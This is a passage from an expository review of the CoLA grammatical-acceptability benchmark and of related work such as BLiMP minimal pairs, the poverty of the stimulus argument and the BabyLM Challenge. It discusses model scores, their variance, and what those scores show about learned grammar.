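| LSTM with ELMo | 2018 | 35.0 |
| GPT | 2018 | 45.4 |
| BERT-base | October 2018 | 52.1 |
| BERT-large | October 2018 | 60.5 |
| MT-DNN with distillation | April 2019 | 65.4 |
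| Five crowdworkers, majority vote | May 2019 | 66.4 |
| RoBERTa, ensemble | July 2019 | 67.8 |
| XLNet, ensemble | July 2019 | 67.8 |
| MT-DNN, ensemble | July 2019 | 68.4 |
| ALICE, ensemble | July 2019 | 68.6 |
| T5, 11 billion weights | October 2019 | 71.6 |

Microsoft's DeBERTa is missing from the table because *DeBERTa* (2020) gives only development scores. The model represents each word by two lists of numbers, one for the word and one for its position. Its large version scored 70.5, ahead of XLNet at 69.0 and RoBERTa at 68.0. These figures are not directly comparable with the human score of 66.4, which is a test score. RoBERTa's developers, for example, stopped training at the point where the development score was highest, which inflates that score slightly.

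### How much the scores vary

A leaderboard shows one score per system, but fine-tuning the same pretrained network twice gives two different scores because the order of the training sentences and the classifier's starting weights are random. Devlin and colleagues noticed that BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small data sets, so they fine-tuned it several times and submitted the version that did best on the development set.

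Warstadt and Bowman measured the variation by fine-tuning BERT-large on CoLA twenty times with identical settings. Five of the runs collapsed to an MCC of 0, presumably because the network gave every sentence the same label. The other fifteen averaged 0.582 with a standard deviation of 0.032, and the best reached 0.622. Leaving out the collapsed runs is reasonable, since a researcher would notice them and start again, but counting them as zeros would lower BERT's mean to 0.44, well below GPT's 0.528.

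GPT's mean is seven points higher than the score Radford and colleagues published for the same pretrained network, so details of the fine-tuning can evidently matter as much as a new model. The original LSTM, by contrast, varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Its encoder was frozen, so only the classifier differed from run to run.

Many leaderboard gains are no larger than this variation. DeBERTa leads RoBERTa by 2.5 points and distillation improved MT-DNN by about three or four, while one standard deviation for BERT-large is 3.2. If MT-DNN varied as much as BERT-large, a gain of that size could easily come from a luckier run. The rise from the 2018 LSTMs to BERT and then to the largest T5 is far too large to come from luck.

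### Training on fewer sentences

The crowdworkers had seen 20 labelled examples before they started, while BERT was fine-tuned on 8,551. To find out how much this difference mattered, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT-large on smaller samples. Its CoLA score fell from 60.5 to 57.6 with 5,000 sentences, 49.0 with 1,000 and 37.2 with 500. They concluded that learning from small data sets was still a challenge for neural networks.

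The comparison with people is unfair to both sides. The workers saw only twenty example sentences, fewer than BERT sees in one batch, and nobody would expect BERT to learn the task from so few. But the workers were adults who had spoken English for decades, so the examples only had to show them what the researchers meant by "acceptable". BERT has to learn from the labels both what the task is and whatever English its pretraining did not cover.

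Part of the drop may also come from the training procedure. Nangia and Bowman kept the settings that Devlin and colleagues had published, which give fewer than 50 updates on 500 sentences, and a longer run might have scored higher. Even so, BERT with 500 labels slightly outscored the ELMo baseline, which had all 8,551. Above 1,000 sentences, each doubling of the training set added a little under four points. As with the LSTMs, the network seems to learn some new facts about English from the labels.

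### Why SuperGLUE left CoLA out

By early July 2019 the best average score on GLUE was 88.4, above the human average of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) therefore built a successor, *SuperGLUE*, from harder tasks. They kept only the two GLUE tasks on which people were still clearly ahead. One is to judge whether a sentence follows from a short text (93.6 for people, 86.3 for the best system), and the other is to identify what a pronoun refers to (about 96 for people, 90.4 for the best system). The remaining six tasks came from an open call for proposals.

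They gave no reason specific to CoLA, but it clearly failed their main criterion, a wide gap between human and machine scores. They rejected a proposed task on recognising well-formed search queries, probably the closest to CoLA among the proposals, because people led BERT by only about six points. On CoLA the best systems were already slightly ahead of people. Another criterion was that most college-educated English speakers could solve the task, and a majority vote of five such speakers might well score no higher than 66.4 on CoLA.

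CoLA dropped out because the gap between models and humans had closed, partly because the human score was low. If a system wrongly accepts as many sentences as it wrongly rejects, and 70% of the sentences are acceptable, its error rate is 0.42 × (1 − MCC). By this estimate, the crowdworkers disagreed with about 14.1% of the labels and ALICE with 13.2%, a difference of about ten sentences on the full test set. T5 disagreed with roughly 12%, or some 127 sentences.

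Whether the models reached the human score also depends on which people they are compared with. T5's 71.6 is slightly above the linguistics students' majority vote if that vote scored 71.3, but clearly below it if it scored 76.1. The comparison is rough in either case, because the students judged different sentences from the ones T5 was scored on.

The term "above human" is even vaguer when applied to GLUE as a whole. In May 2019, models led the crowdworkers by about 9 to 13 points on a task about duplicate questions, whose labels Nangia and Bowman found hard to capture in written instructions. That lead raised the models' average scores without showing that they understood English better than people. Declerck and colleagues report that the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard by 2023. Models took only a little longer to pass the human average on GLUE's successor,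 SuperGLUE. A DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion weights did so in December 2020, scoring 89.9 against 89.8.

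## Which constructions models got right and wrong

Two models with the same MCC can make quite different mistakes. One may have a rough grasp of every construction in CoLA, while the other judges short statements perfectly and guesses at questions. To find out what their LSTMs had learned, Warstadt and colleagues generated five sets of very simple sentences, each about a single contrast. A year later, Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Grammatical Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, sorted CoLA's own development sentences by construction and compared the best LSTM with GPT and BERT. (They later changed the first word of the title to *Linguistic*.)

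### Five generated test sets

A few rules generate each set by combining words from short lists. Warstadt and colleagues kept noun phrases to one or two words and chose words that go together, so that wrong answers would mostly come from the contrast being tested. They expected most people to be able to judge every sentence correctly.

The first set tests basic word order. It combines ten subjects, two verbs and five objects into 100 sentences such as *Bo read the book*, and adds four scrambled versions of each, such as *\*Bo the book read* and *\*read Bo the book*. The sixth order, *the book Bo read*, is left out, presumably because speakers use it for emphasis. The best network had an MCC of 0.988, which corresponds to about two mistakes in 500 sentences.

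In an earlier version of their paper, Warstadt and colleagues called this a striking result for a learner with no built-in grammar. They added that the network need not have notions like subject and object, only regularities that line up with them. Linguists have the same problem, since judgments alone cannot prove that a grammar describes what is in speakers' heads. A simpler reason for caution is that the encoder was pretrained partly to tell ordinary sentences from shuffled ones, so word order was the only one of the five contrasts it had been trained on directly.

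The second set has 260 pairs like *What did John fry?* and *\*What did John fry the potato?* A question word at the front needs a gap later in the sentence, but in the second question *the potato* fills that gap. The gap is never more than three words from *what*. Even so, the trained classifiers scored between 0.000 and 0.184, little or no better than guessing. The LSTM language model with a fitted cut-off scored 0.601, which is equivalent to getting about 80% of the sentences right, since half of them are acceptable.

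This result seems odd at first, because the classifiers with ELMo-style embeddings took the same language model's internal states as input. Part of the explanation is probably that the Min-1 score depends on the least expected word in the sentence. After *What did John fry*, a language model that has kept track of *what* should give a high probability to the question ending there. *The*, normally the most common word in English, then becomes much less likely than usual, and Min-1 detects this drop. The classifiers had to find the same clue in a single vector for the whole sentence, produced by an encoder trained mostly on more obvious errors.

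The third set is about verbs. *Kelly popped the bubble*, *The bubble popped* and *Kelly blew the bubble* are all acceptable, but *\*The bubble blew* is not. *Pop* allows the thing that changes to be the subject, without any mention of who caused the change, but *blow* does not. The ranking was reversed on this set, with the best trained classifier scoring 0.633 and the language model only 0.270.

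The labels seem to have mattered more for verbs. Whether a verb behaves like *pop* or like *blow* is partly a fact about that verb, and CoLA's training sentences contain many such facts, largely from Levin's book. A language model has to infer them from what people write. *Blew* often appears without an object in ordinary text (*the wind blew*), so the word itself doesn't look wrong in *\*The bubble blew*. More training text didn't guarantee better knowledge of verbs. In the earlier version of the paper, the classifier with GloVe embeddings did worst on the sentences from Levin's book, which surprised Warstadt and colleagues because GloVe had by far the most training text.

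The fourth set tests subject-verb agreement, which allows *the kid plays* and excludes *\*the kid play*. The language model scored 0.599, and no trained classifier scored above 0.302. The fifth set tests whether a reflexive pronoun matches the phrase it refers to, as in *Sally kissed herself* but not *\*Sally kissed himself*. No model scored above 0.152 on this set.

### Why the classifiers failed on agreement

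The agreement result was puzzling because *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* had reported that an LSTM trained only to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural was wrong just 0.83% of the time. The generated sentences should have been easier, since a subject of one or two words leaves little room for a misleading noun before the verb.

Warstadt and colleagues pointed out that such errors are rare in CoLA. If errors of word form are as rare in the training set as in the development set, the training set has roughly 500 of them, and only some involve subject-verb agreement. The network in the 2016 experiment was trained only on subject-verb agreement.

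That can't be the whole explanation, because the language model was trained on no labelled errors and scored about twice as high as the best classifier. The earlier version of the paper mentions another handicap, though Warstadt and colleagues acknowledged that the language model shares it. These networks treat *play* and *plays* as two unrelated vocabulary items, so they can't use the ending that *plays* shares with *runs*.

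The training task probably matters most. In the 2016 experiments, a network trained as an ordinary language model had an error rate of 6.78%, against 0.83% for the one trained to predict verb number. It also did worse than a simple baseline that saw only the nouns in the sentence, though that baseline was trained on verb number too. Labelling whole sentences as right or wrong was also somewhat harder for an LSTM than predicting the number of the verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough and that a network needed a more direct signal. A CoLA label is a very indirect signal about agreement, because it marks a sentence as unacceptable without identifying the faulty word, and in nearly all cases the fault has nothing to do with agreement. The CoLA encoder was also frozen, so the labels could not change how it represented verbs.

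Language models did better in later studies. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, repeated the 2016 test and found that LSTMs with enough capacity do learn agreement from predicting words. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises an experiment by Gulordava and colleagues, whose LSTM language model handled agreement well even in sentences made nonsensical by replacing their words, where it could not have relied on meaning.

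*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) cites two studies suggesting that the networks' success at number agreement came at least partly from simple heuristics, such as giving the verb the number of the first noun in the sentence. This heuristic works for *The friends of my sister's boss* unless another noun comes first, and it should nearly always work on the generated CoLA set, where subjects are very short. So the difficulty of the structure can't explain the classifiers' low scores on that set. Either the encoder did not record the number of the subject and the verb clearly enough, or the classifier never learned to compare them.

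### Annotating the development set

Generated sets cover only the contrasts their makers thought of. Warstadt and Bowman wanted to see how models did on the much more varied sentences in CoLA itself, so one of them, a linguistics PhD student, marked all 1,043 development sentences for 63 grammatical features. He had first tested other versions of the scheme on several hundred CoLA sentences from outside the development set. The 63 minor features are grouped under 15 major ones, and a sentence has a major feature if it has any of the minor features in that group. The table shows three major features, the category for plain sentences, and, in the last two rows, two minor features.

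| Feature | What it marks | Examples | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | An ordinary verb with its usual arguments and no modifiers | *John owns the book*; *\*Herself likes Mary's mother* | 87 |
| Argument alternations | An argument added or left out, a passive, or a verb with three or more arguments | *Martha carved the baby a toy out of wood*; *\*Kim put in the box* | 421 |
| Adjunct | Optional modifiers, and particles such as *up* in *look up* | *John often meets Mary*; *\*The argument was summed by the coach up* | 226 |
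| Question | Questions, embedded questions and relative clauses | *Who always drinks milk?*; *\*The book what inspired them was very long* | 222 |
| Reflexive | A pronoun ending in *-self* or *-selves* | *Which pictures of himself does John like?*; *\*Ourselves like ourselves* | 60 |
| Dislocation | A phrase outside its usual place | *The men will all leave*; *\*Mickey looked up it* | 56 |

Most sentences have several features. For example, *\*I know that Meg's attracted to Harry, but they don't know who* counts as having a verb with a prepositional phrase, an embedded question, coordination and ellipsis. The sentence is unacceptable because the first half already names Harry, so there is no unidentified person for *who* to refer to, and not because of any of these features.

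Warstadt and Bowman then trained the LSTM from the original CoLA paper, GPT and BERT on CoLA 20 times each. The mean test scores were 0.320 for the LSTM, 0.528 for GPT and 0.582 for BERT. For each feature, they calculated the MCC on only the development sentences with that feature and averaged the results over the runs.

MCC cannot measure performance on "Violations", one of the 15 major features. This feature covers 145 sentences with an error of meaning, an error of inflection or agreement, or an extra or missing word. All of them are unacceptable by definition, so the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero whatever the model answers. A model that rejected all 62 sentences with inflection or agreement errors would get the same score as a model that accepted them all.

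The first version of the study nevertheless reports that hardly any model learned morphological agreement, and that the transformers had no advantage on it. This measure can't support either claim. The 2018 paper, which ranked sentences with violations among the hardest for its LSTM, used the same annotations and probably has the same problem. The study's main analysis uses only 13 major and 59 minor features, exactly the number left after removing violations (three minor features) and imperatives (one minor feature, with 12 sentences). The generated sets are therefore much better evidence about agreement in these early models, although they cover only the LSTMs.

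### Results by construction

All three models did best on simple sentences. They also did well on sentences with unusual argument structures, such as passives, extra objects and verbs with three arguments, scoring close to their overall averages. This fits their good scores on the generated *pop* and *blow* sentences. But the scores are close to average partly because argument alternations appear in 40% of the development sentences, and a group that large strongly affects the average. If the training set is similar, the models also had thousands of labelled examples to learn these patterns from.

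Questions were hard for every model. Warstadt and Bowman suggest the cause is the long-distance dependency between the question word and its gap, and one comparison in their results supports this. Models did better on sentences with an embedded statement (*I think Bo's crazy*) or an embedded infinitive (*Bo wants to win*) than on those with an embedded question (*I know who you are*) or a relative clause (*Bo saw the guy who left*). All four put one verb phrase inside another, but only the last two usually have a question-like word linked to a gap, so embedding alone probably doesn't explain why they are harder.

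BERT and GPT far outperformed the LSTM on most features, with the largest leads where related words can be separated. Examples are reflexives, as in *Bo tries to love himself*, where *himself* must match *Bo*, and dislocation, as in *Bo practiced on the train an important presentation*, where *on the train* separates *practiced* from its object. Warstadt and Bowman think this advantage may be partly due to the transformer design, which relates every word directly to every other.

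That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment could not isolate the effect of the design. The transformers had also trained on much more text than the LSTM, and their encoders were fine-tuned while the LSTM's was frozen. The samples are also small, and with about 60 sentences, an MCC is uncertain by about 0.2 either way. Running each model 20 times does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same sentences.

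The LSTM roughly kept up with the transformers on adjuncts and did particularly well on particles, as in *Bo looked the word up*. But only 33 sentences have particles, fewer than the 50 that Warstadt and Bowman had set as their minimum for discussing a feature. The broader result for adjuncts is firmer, since the 2018 paper had already found, to its authors' surprise, that the LSTM did better on sentences with adjuncts than on the average sentence.

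Other transformers did less well on adjuncts. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) used the same annotations to test BERT-base and XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, after fine-tuning both on CoLA. Scores were high on simple sentences and unusual argument structures, and moderate on questions, as in 2019. But they were also only moderate on adjuncts, and on a group that includes comparatives and words like *any*. So questions were difficult for several models, while performance on adjuncts seems to depend on the model.

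The Japanese corpus *JCoLA* (2023) gave broadly similar results for nine kinds of language model. It sorted its out-of-domain sentences into 12 phenomena. The models were good at local relations such as argument structure. They were weaker on verbal agreement over a distance and on negative polarity items, the Japanese counterparts of words like *any* and *ever*, which need something like a negation elsewhere in the sentence. Several models beat people in-domain, but none did out-of-domain. The out-of-domain result was nearly guaranteed, because that set included only sentences that crowdworkers had judged correctly.

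Another weakness of all comparisons between constructions is that the MCC depends on the share of unacceptable sentences, not only on how well the model classifies them and the acceptable ones. Suppose a model accepts 90% of acceptable sentences and rejects 60% of unacceptable ones in every construction. Its MCC will be 0.53 on a construction where 30% of the sentences are unacceptable and 0.42 on one where 10% are. The second construction looks harder, although the model handles both equally well. A difference of 0.1 between constructions therefore means little unless they have similar shares of unacceptable sentences.

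### Sentence length

The scores of BERT and GPT fell steadily as sentences got longer, while the LSTM's fell more erratically. Sentences of one to three words were an exception, and Warstadt and Bowman think they may contain too little information to judge. On the longest sentences, BERT scored well above GPT and recovered slightly, but Warstadt and Bowman considered this recovery somewhat unreliable.

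Long sentences may be hard because of their length or because of what they contain. One development sentence is about an administration's *statement that it is willing to meet a student group* and ends with *but I'm not sure which one*. Its 21 words include a clause attached to a noun, an infinitive, coordination, an embedded question and ellipsis. A linguist illustrating a long-distance dependency has to write a sentence long enough to hold one, so it is hard to separate the two causes in a collection of such examples.

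### What a low score on a feature can mean

Warstadt and Bowman describe their results as purely correlational. Their annotations record which constructions a sentence contains, but its acceptability label may depend on something else in the sentence. For example, a model could do badly on embedded questions because those sentences happen to contain difficult verbs.

The features also overlap. Of the 1,953 possible pairs of minor features, 60 have a correlation of 0.2 or more, and six of those reach 0.6 or more. Some overlaps follow from the definitions or from English grammar. For example, phrases with *by* mostly occur in passives, and those two features have a correlation of 0.68. Other overlaps come from the choice of publications. Chung and colleagues' article on sluicing, for instance, created the link between embedded questions and ellipsis.

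The most important uncertainty is why a model fails on a construction. Its encoder may lack the relevant grammar, or CoLA's training sentences may give the classifier too few examples to learn from. Warstadt and Bowman say they can't tell these causes apart with certainty, and they trust the results for the major features more because each covers many varied sentences.

Cherniavskii and colleagues offer some evidence that a classifier can miss information that a network contains. They froze BERT-base and trained a single layer on its summary of each sentence. That layer scored only 0.037 on the in-domain development set and 0.082 on the out-of-domain one. They then examined the same frozen network's attention weights, which record how strongly it relates each word to each other word. Treating the words as points and the weights as links, they removed the weaker links step by step and recorded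 properties such as how many separate groups and loops remained. A simple classifier using these measurements scored 0.420 on both sets.

So the frozen network held a good deal of information related to acceptability that a simple classifier could not extract from its sentence summary. Adding the same measurements raised fine-tuned BERT-base's score from 0.580 to 0.725 in-domain, but only from 0.536 to 0.565 out-of-domain. Much of the information they added was apparently useful only for sentences like those in training.

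To find out whether a construction causes the errors, researchers need sentences in which nothing else varies. In *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*, Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018) had already built such sentences for verbs. Their five sets, totalling nearly 10,000 labelled sentences, test whether networks encode which sentence patterns each verb allows. Warstadt and Bowman recommended the same approach for questions, inflection errors and long-distance dependencies. Researchers could then, for example, lengthen a dependency one word at a time while controlling for sentence length and word choice.

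## What a score shows about learned grammar

T5's score of 71.6 on CoLA is above the 66.4 of GLUE's crowdworkers and roughly level with 71.3, the lower of the two published figures for the linguistics students' majority vote. To conclude from this that T5 has learned English grammar, one needs four premises:

1. The labels reflect the grammar of English, and a network cannot match most of them by some easier route.
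2. The network had already learned the grammar from ordinary text, and training on CoLA only showed it what kind of answer to give.
3. Its success carries over to new sentences from new publications.
4. Agreement with people's judgments is evidence of linguistic competence.

### Easier routes to the right label

In a sample checked by linguistics students, more than one label in ten conflicted with the majority judgment. Such errors mostly lower a good model's score, so they are no reason to distrust a high one. Shortcuts are a bigger worry, because a network might learn that sentences with rare words are more often bad, or recognise the style of a publication that prints many bad examples.

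Recognizing the style of a publication can't help a model much in judging whether its sentences are acceptable. The share of acceptable sentences ranges from 57% in Sag's article on relative clauses to 85% in Miller's textbook. However, the shares and sizes of the 23 publications imply that even a program that could name the publication behind every sentence, and knew each publication's exact share, could not get an MCC above about 0.13 from this alone.

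Word choice and length seem to help even less. The 2018 model that only added up word embeddings could use both cues, since a sum grows with the number of words. Its MCC was still below 0.1.

A transformer could still rely on subtler cues. It could reject *\*Maryann should leaving* because *leaving* hardly ever follows *should*, without having learned a general rule about auxiliary verbs. This is arguably a legitimate cue, since the pattern is part of English. But a model that relied on neighbouring words would make mistakes when the relevant words are far apart, and a single CoLA score does not show whether it makes them.

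### What came from the labels

The 2018 experiments give some support to the idea that the encoders learned grammar before they saw CoLA's labels. Classifiers that never trained on CoLA scored well above chance, and the others learned much of what they did from about 300 labelled sentences. But researchers froze those encoders and fine-tuned all the later transformers, so this idea is hardest to defend for the scores that reached the human level.

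Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), two of whom had helped to compile CoLA, argue in *BLiMP* that after supervised training, nobody can separate what the encoder already knew from what it learned from the labels. Their results contain a likely example. Warstadt and Bowman had found that argument structure, the patterns that verbs allow, was one of the strongest areas for classifiers trained on CoLA. It was one of the weaker areas for language models on BLiMP, which involves no training on labels. An LSTM got 73.2% of the argument-structure items right, barely more than the 71.9% of a model that looks only four words back. The BLiMP researchers point out that a large part of CoLA is about argument structure, so the classifiers had plenty of labelled examples to learn from. The comparison is rough because the models and sentences also differ, but it fits the other evidence that CoLA's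 labels teach facts about verbs.

The evidence that success carries over to new publications is mixed. The LSTMs' MCC was about 0.08 lower, on average, on publications held out of training. The later leaderboard scores don't help answer the question, because GLUE combines results on familiar and unfamiliar publications into one number. Even the out-of-domain sentences come from the same tradition of example-writing, so they can fairly test whether a network has memorised the 17 books and articles it was trained on, but they give only limited evidence that it has learned a rule.

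### The poverty of the stimulus argument

Whether a network got its grammar from text or from labels matters a great deal in linguistics, because of an argument that Chomsky made in 1965. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in steps that amount to the following:

1. A child learning a language has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
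2. The speech that the child hears is limited and noisy, and most of the possible rules fit it.
3. Children reliably settle on the correct rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a learner with only general-purpose methods could do this.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to the correct rule.

The usual example is the yes/no question. To turn *The girl can swim* into a question, a speaker moves *can* to the front. A child could infer that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for *The girl who can swim will win*. Moving the first auxiliary gives *\*Can the girl who swim will win?* and moving the main one gives *Will the girl who can swim win?* Only sentences like this distinguish the rules, and children rarely hear them. Yang and colleagues cite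 an estimate of less than 0.1% of the sentences addressed to children, and found 0.22% in their own corpus. Yet children consistently use the right rule from the age of about four and a half.

Hearing that *\*Can the girl who swim will win?* is wrong would help the child, but parents don't present such sentences and point out the error. Linguists call information about what is not possible negative evidence, and a premise of the argument is that children get almost none. Opponents accept this premise but dispute the step about general-purpose methods, because they think related constructions give a good general learner enough indirect evidence.

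A neural network is a general learner that researchers can test. According to Warstadt and colleagues, Chomsky's argument implies that a network that starts with no principles of syntax and gets no more data than a child must fall short of human accuracy on acceptability judgments. If such a network matched human accuracy, on CoLA or on one construction, that would limit the range of constructions for which the argument can hold.

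They also stressed that a classifier like theirs could not refute the argument, however well it did, because unacceptable examples play no apparent role in a child's learning. CoLA's training set has about 2,500 of them. Each one is evidence that some rule is too permissive, which is the kind of evidence the child is supposed to lack. A network's success after training on these examples would therefore not show whether a learner could succeed without them.

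They defended the approach by arguing that the classifiers needed little labelled data. Of the 300 labelled sentences that gave the classifiers most of the benefit, fewer than 100 were unacceptable, and the encoders had trained on about as much text as a child hears. This makes the network's evidence more like a child's, but still not equivalent, because a hundred unacceptable sentences, each chosen by a linguist to expose one wrong rule, are far more informative than a hundred random mistakes.

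CoLA also doesn't test some of the grammatical knowledge that the argument is about. Native speakers know that Bo is the one being pleased in *Bo is easy to please* and the one doing the pleasing in *Bo is eager to please*. Both sentences are acceptable, so a classifier can label them correctly without knowing this difference. Warstadt and colleagues mention this limit and credit the example to Berwick and others.

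BERT and its successors added a second problem, the amount of text they were trained on. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) notes that BERT trained on far more text than a person encounters, and on different kinds, and calls for repeating the experiments with less. A network's results therefore bear on Chomsky's argument only if it learns without labels and from about as many words as a child hears. Minimal pairs made it possible to test a network without training it on labels.

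### How BLiMP works

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has the same first author as CoLA. It consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words annotated with their grammatical properties. The sentences in a pair have the same length and differ either in one vocabulary item or only in word order.

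To score a language model, researchers calculate the probability of each sentence by multiplying the probabilities the model gives its words, each based on the words before it. In the pair *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *\*These casseroles disgusts Kayla*, the first two words are the same, so their probabilities cancel out. If the model gives *disgust* a probability of 0.0004 and *disgusts* 0.0001, and gives *Kayla* the same probability after both, the acceptable sentence is four times as probable and the model gets the pair right. Guessing would score 50%. The method needs no classifier, cut-off or labels.

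Twenty people chose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. Individual answers matched the intended ones 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 96.4% of the time. The researchers dropped two other sets because the majority disagreed with the intended answers too often. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for people and four models. The LSTM and Transformer-XL, a transformer, were both trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, while GPT-2 was trained on roughly 8 billion words from the web.

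| | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 sets | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Reflexive agreement (*girls … themselves*) | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Question words and gaps | 60.2 | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Argument structure | 71.9 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
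| *Ever*, *any* and similar words | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, and its low score shows that local word patterns alone don't solve most of BLiMP. All the neural models did well on agreement, where the 2018 CoLA classifiers had failed, but badly on islands. Because the LSTM and Transformer-XL did about equally well, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues concluded that the amount of training text mattered more than the design. They estimated that the two models would need well over 10²⁰ words to match people on islands and on words like *ever*. The estimate assumed that only the amount of text would change, but later models with better designs have done much better overall on the same amount.

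A good score on an area of grammar doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule. In *Brett knew what many waiters find*, the word *what* requires a gap after *find*. Without such a word there can be no gap, so *\*Brett knew that many waiters find* is ungrammatical. The models detected when a required gap was missing, as in *\*Brett knew what many waiters find the key*, but mostly failed to detect a gap that should not be there. A model that had learned how question words and gaps go together would get both right. The researchers use this case to warn that drawing any conclusion about a rule requires several sets of pairs.

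### What pairs gain and lose

The main advantage of minimal pairs over CoLA is that the result reflects only what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers can also use a program to generate as many pairs as they need for one construction, whereas CoLA's development set has only 60 sentences with reflexives.

Testing with pairs of template-generated sentences also has considerable drawbacks. Templates produce some silly sentences, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Requiring both sentences to be the same length rules out most kinds of ellipsis, and the pairs don't test which phrase an ordinary pronoun can refer to. CoLA's examples are much more varied, and they come from linguists looking for counterexamples to one another's theories. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that choosing between two sentences also differs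 from the single-sentence judgments that linguists usually collect.

The probability of a whole sentence can also mislead. Suppose a model wrongly finds *is* more probable than *are* after *the cats*. It may still get *The cats are numerous* right, because *numerous* is so much more probable after *are*. The BLiMP paper checked for this by comparing probabilities only at the word that determines whether the sentence is grammatical. The overall results were similar, although Transformer-XL did much better on agreement with this method.

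### Probability and grammaticality

Leivada and colleagues (2024) objected that people can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without a second sentence to compare it with. They argued that if probability reflected grammar, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The reply of Hu and colleagues turns their point about likely and unlikely messages into a formula. A speaker has a message *m* to express and either follows the grammar (*g* = 1) or makes a slip (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

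P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*), summed over all *m* and *g*

If slips are rare, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the probability of its message, P(*m*). An ungrammatical sentence one slip away has a probability of about ε · A · P(*m*), where ε is the chance of a slip and A depends on how many different slips are possible and how common the neighbouring messages are. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels P(*m*) and leaves about ε · A.

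Suppose that ε · A is one in a thousand. A good sentence with an ordinary message might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and its bad partner 10⁻²³. Another good sentence with a strange message might have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Comparing the two sentences in the pair gives the right answer, but any cut-off low enough to accept the strange sentence also accepts the bad one. So we should expect a cut-off to fail even for a model that has learned the grammar, though Leivada and colleagues took this failure as evidence against the models.

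Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on five English collections, including CoLA's training sentences. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. None of the five scoring methods they tried had an AUC above 0.75. On matched pairs, the models scored the good sentence higher about 80% of the time. Matching therefore helps less than the theory might suggest, at least compared with the best scoring methods, which correct for length.

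The theory explains why a cut-off fails, but it doesn't fully answer Leivada and colleagues. People can judge *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* to be well formed even though its message is absurd, so they can separate grammar from message without a second sentence for comparison. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test must suit the learner, just as nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This seems right as a warning against concluding too much from a failure, but it gives no reason to think that a model has the ability people have. A classifier applied to a network's internal states might show that it does, but that would raise the question about the labels again.

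### How far neighbouring words explain success

A model could also choose correctly within a pair by relying on familiar word sequences. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested this for words like *anymore* and *ever*, which linguists call negative polarity items. These words usually need a negation or something similar, so *She does not drink milk anymore* is good and *\*She drinks milk anymore* is bad. The study tested 12 multilingual models with 1 to 70 billion weights on 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, mostly made by editing real sentences from annotated collections.

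They then sorted the pairs by whether a 5-gram model got them right. The 12 models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on the others. The 5-gram model's success or failure on a pair predicted the models' errors better than any other factor the researchers examined, including the language, the distance between the polarity item and the negation, and the variety of contexts each item allows. They recommend that every such benchmark report an n-gram baseline.

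A score on minimal pairs is an imperfect measure of grammar, because a model can earn part of it without any grammatical knowledge. But this effect shrinks steadily with model size in every family. The gap was 13.1 points for the Gemma model with 1 billion weights and 2.8 for the one with 27 billion. The larger Gemma correctly judged 96.1% of the pairs that the 5-gram model got wrong. Five-word sequences cannot explain this result, since they favour the wrong sentence on those pairs. Distance probably accounts for some of the difficulty too, because a 5-gram model fails when the negation is far away, and all the models were less accurate at greater distances.

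Some of the pairs were also faulty. Speakers of 17 of the languages reviewed a sample, and in 9.6% of their judgments they flagged the pair for not showing the intended contrast. In English, the figure was 30%. Two-thirds of the sample were pairs that the models had gotten most strongly right or wrong, so the rate in the whole benchmark is probably different. After the review, the researchers corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

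### Training on as many words as a child hears

Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly competition to train the best model on a limited number of words. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million, and BLiMP is one of the main tests.

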